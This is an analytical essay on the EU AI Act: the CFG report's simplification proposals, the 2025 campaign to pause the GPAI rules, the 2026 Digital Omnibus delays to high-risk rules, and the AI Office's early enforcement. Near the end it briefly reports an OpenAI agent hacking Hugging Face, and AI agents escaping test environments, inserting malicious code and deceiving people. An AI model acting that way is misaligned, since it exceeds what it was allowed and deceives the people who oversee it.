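In early 2026, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* called for the EU to simplify its digital rules, including the AI Act, while keeping their main protections. Reddel wrote the paper, which recommends twenty policies for Europe, with five others. He has made no known public statement on whether the EU should postpone any part of the Act. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the original dates for the rules on GPAI models.

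### What Reddel has signed

Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, including Reddel and Juijn, argued that unclear and overlapping rules discourage start-ups, and that many businesses may avoid AI because they don't know what the law requires. They wanted the EU to clarify ambiguous requirements, merge duplicate ones and cut paperwork where risks are low, so authorities could focus on the most dangerous uses. They thought the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package of proposed amendments to EU digital laws, could do this "without eliminating substantive protections".

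The report is most specific about the Code of Practice and does not list which articles of the AI Act should stay. It recommends that the EU promote the Code's Safety and Security chapter as a model for the rest of the world. Countries such as the UK and Japan could agree to treat a company that follows the Code as meeting their own rules. The argument is partly commercial, since most leading American companies have signed the Code and one European standard is easier for them to follow than 27 national ones. Promoting the Code abroad would be awkward if the EU suspended the duties the Code explains, but the report does not discuss that possibility.

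The authors also suggest raising the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because frontier models now use more computation and training methods are changing. They do not propose a new figure. If the EU chose 10^26 FLOP, a model with 400 billion parameters would enter the strict class after about 42 trillion training tokens instead of 4.2 trillion. This would spare smaller developers a lot of work.

But it differs from Juijn's 2024 proposal to add a stricter class above 10^26 and keep the existing one. Raising the threshold without adding a class would only reduce the number of models covered. Changes in training methods are also a doubtful reason to raise it, since more efficient training is an argument for a lower threshold.

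Another suggestion is for experts to review the Code's requirements every three months, since the EU usually takes years to revise a law. This fits the speed of AI development, but the same list of suggestions also includes making the rules predictable. A company that has just paid for one set of tests will not want a different set next quarter. Frequent reviews would probably work best if they updated the tests but not the underlying duties.

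### How much of Europe's lag comes from regulation

The report's own evidence suggests that regulation is only one of several causes of Europe's weakness in AI, and probably not the largest. Postponing the AI Act would not change the others. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Its industrial electricity cost 158% more than America's in 2023, and permits and a grid connection for new power plants routinely take five to nine years. EU pension funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, about a hundredth of the American share.

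The evidence that regulation drives companies away is weaker. Janků and colleagues note that about 30% of European "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion, moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, but they also use this figure to argue for better capital markets. The Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021, so the Act cannot explain those departures, although older rules may have contributed. Janků and colleagues also note that European start-ups received 12% of global AI venture funding in early 2024, while American ones received 74%. Investors may have been worried about the coming law by then, but the gap existed long before it.

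Seven CFG staff scored more than forty possible policies for urgency, difficulty and political feasibility. The six they rated most urgent covered capital markets, government hiring, computing infrastructure, cyber defence, protecting models against misuse, and safety research. Simplifying regulation got two stars out of three for urgency, but the paper's conclusion lists it among the measures that cannot wait.

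Reddel had emphasised public investment before. The Centre for Future Generations' press release on the EU's plans for AI in science, *The RAISE trilemma*, lists an article in which he and Pataki urged the Commission to be more ambitious on advanced AI. The list also summarises the case for a "CERN for AI", which is that Europe needs large investments and a joint initiative to pool its resources and talent.

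By 2026 Reddel and his co-authors thought Europe was unlikely to build models that could compete with the best American and Chinese ones. They still wanted the laboratory, but mainly to research trustworthy AI and to give Europe enough expertise to check foreign companies' safety claims. They wrote that the EU could not leave this problem to those companies or "rely on regulation alone". In this version the laboratory helps the EU enforce the rules, because a regulator needs to understand the most advanced models to supervise them well.

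None of this shows how much the GPAI rules themselves harm Europe. The strict duties fall mostly on American companies, so suspending them would do little to help European developers directly. The indirect harm could be larger if those companies release their models late in Europe or not at all, a concern the report also raises. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. But that dispute was mainly about data protection law, and the report does not separate the effect of the AI Act from that of other laws.

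### The campaign to stop the clock

The campaign for a delay grew quickly in the months before the GPAI duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that Poland, which then chaired meetings of EU ministers, was to propose a "stop-the-clock" mechanism on 6 June. They strongly supported it, arguing that the Act was too broad and unclear and was already hurting developers and small businesses. Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that member states and the Commission's technology chief had also backed the idea of delaying parts of the Act, though they were likely to disagree about how far the delay should go.

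On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI, sent the Commission a letter asking it to pause both the GPAI duties and the high-risk rules for two years. They wanted the EU to use the time to simplify the rules. Most of these companies buy or build on AI models, so the pressure for a delay did not come only from a few American laboratories.

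They had a strong case on timing. The Code of Practice was two months overdue on the day of the letter. When it appeared a week later, companies had about three weeks to read it, decide whether to sign and change how they worked. Companies that guess what a vague duty means may spend a lot of money on the wrong thing, and small companies can least afford that mistake.

Some critics thought haste had damaged the law itself. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* cites an interview with Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission. ChatGPT appeared a week before the member states were due to settle their position, and Mazzini said its release put negotiators under enormous time pressure. *Should the EU pause its AI Act*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, finds problems in the Act's basic legal concepts as well as in the GPAI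 rules. It calls for the EU to halt the law and write a better one, if it needs one at all.

After the GPAI duties had begun, Meta (2025) made a broader complaint in a submission of 14 October 2025 on the planned Digital Omnibus. It argued that Europe had too many digital laws and regulators, and that complying with them all was damaging Europe's competitiveness. Meta took this argument from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on the European economy also influenced Reddel and his co-authors. Meta and CFG therefore agree on part of the problem, but they disagree about the Code, which CFG wants to spread and Meta refused to sign.

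### Why a pause made less sense for GPAI models

The arguments for delay are much stronger for high-risk systems than for GPAI models. The high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses, and the technical standards explaining them were late. The strictest GPAI duties affect a handful of large companies, several of which already tested their models in similar ways.

The Act already gave GPAI providers a grace period in practice, because they had at least a year to adjust before the AI Office could fine them. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, nevertheless said in July 2025 that "there is no stop the clock" and no grace period, according to Anticoruptie.md's *The Wrong Pause* (2025).

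By the time the duties applied, companies had both the Code and the guidelines the Commission published on 18 July. The guidelines explained when a business that adapts someone else's model becomes its provider, which had been one of small businesses' main worries. As a rule, this happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than a small software firm could afford.

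A late pause would also have been unfair to companies that had prepared. A developer that had hired evaluators and improved its security would have paid for this early, while a rival that had done nothing would have had two more years. Next time, both would have good reason to wait and see whether the EU would keep its deadline.

There was also a practical obstacle. *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back time on AI*, by the communications consultancy Kreab, pointed out that the EU would have had to rush an amendment through Parliament and the member states before August.

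The same incentive to wait affects governments. The head of an association of testing companies told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Without those authorities, the companies that check high-risk products could not get official approval to do so. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe called the debate a "vicious circle". Governments that expect a delay can put off preparing, and their lack of preparation then becomes an argument for the delay.

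The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) proposes that the EU instead collect data on how the law is working and revise it when, for example, reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs pass a set level. This resembles the regular reviews that Reddel and his co-authors want for the Code. Data-based revision would be more useful than a pause, which gives companies time but does not clarify unclear rules. But the EU would have to agree on the trigger levels in advance, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

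### What the EU changed

The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Businesses would have had more time but no firm start date to plan around.

Negotiators from Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after talks almost collapsed in late April, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

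The EU had formally adopted the amendments by August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) confirms that the amendments postponed the main high-risk requirements but did not affect the AI Office's new powers over GPAI providers. Certain transparency duties also started on 2 August, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

The business leaders therefore got most of what they wanted on high-risk systems and nothing on the GPAI dates. This was a reasonable compromise, because the missing standards were a real problem for high-risk systems, while GPAI providers had had a code to follow for a year. It also kept the part of the law that Reddel and his co-authors valued most, although they had not asked for this split.

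The amendments also gave the AI Office more work. It now supervises many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as the models themselves. The Commission has drafted rules of procedure for these cases, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* comments on them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

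The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a few days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) reported both events in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* and wrote that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. It still had 36 in October, according to Stan (2026) in *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance*.

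A unit of 36 people is better than the ten specialists Juijn feared in 2024. Epoch AI counted about 30 models in mid-2025, which would give the unit roughly one person per model. There are more models now, and some of the 36 may not be technical staff.

It is still a small team for the job. Suppose it wanted to test 30 models once for each of the Code's four compulsory risks. That makes 120 evaluations. If each took three people 20 working days, the total would be

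120 × 3 × 20 = 7,200 working days,

or about 33 people working full time for a year. Almost nobody would be left to read companies' safety reports or investigate incidents. The unit can appoint outside experts, and it does not need to test every model itself, but it has to choose its cases carefully.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It made its first formal requests in August, and by late November it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. There have been no public reports of a fine, or of an order to restrict or withdraw a model.

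Four months is too short a time to call this a failure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office's powers are meant to escalate, beginning with requests for documents, but argues that its first months will influence whether companies take the Code seriously. Other companies will notice if one gives a poor answer and the office does nothing about it.

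Uuk reported in October that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had promised to keep enforcing the rules despite American opposition to international AI regulation. She cited cases from the summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

The AI Office has also begun some of the monitoring that CFG wanted from a foresight unit. On 16 November it gave the Act's advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society, an overview of new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The overview covered current developments rather than providing the forecasts CFG had in mind, but it could help the office decide which models to examine first.

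Staffing may be harder to fix. The Digital Omnibus changed companies' deadlines, but the AI Office still has to compete for staff with the companies it supervises. Janků and colleagues want governments to pay AI experts nearly as much as industry does, and rate this among their six most urgent measures. They also say public institutions need more freedom in how they hire.
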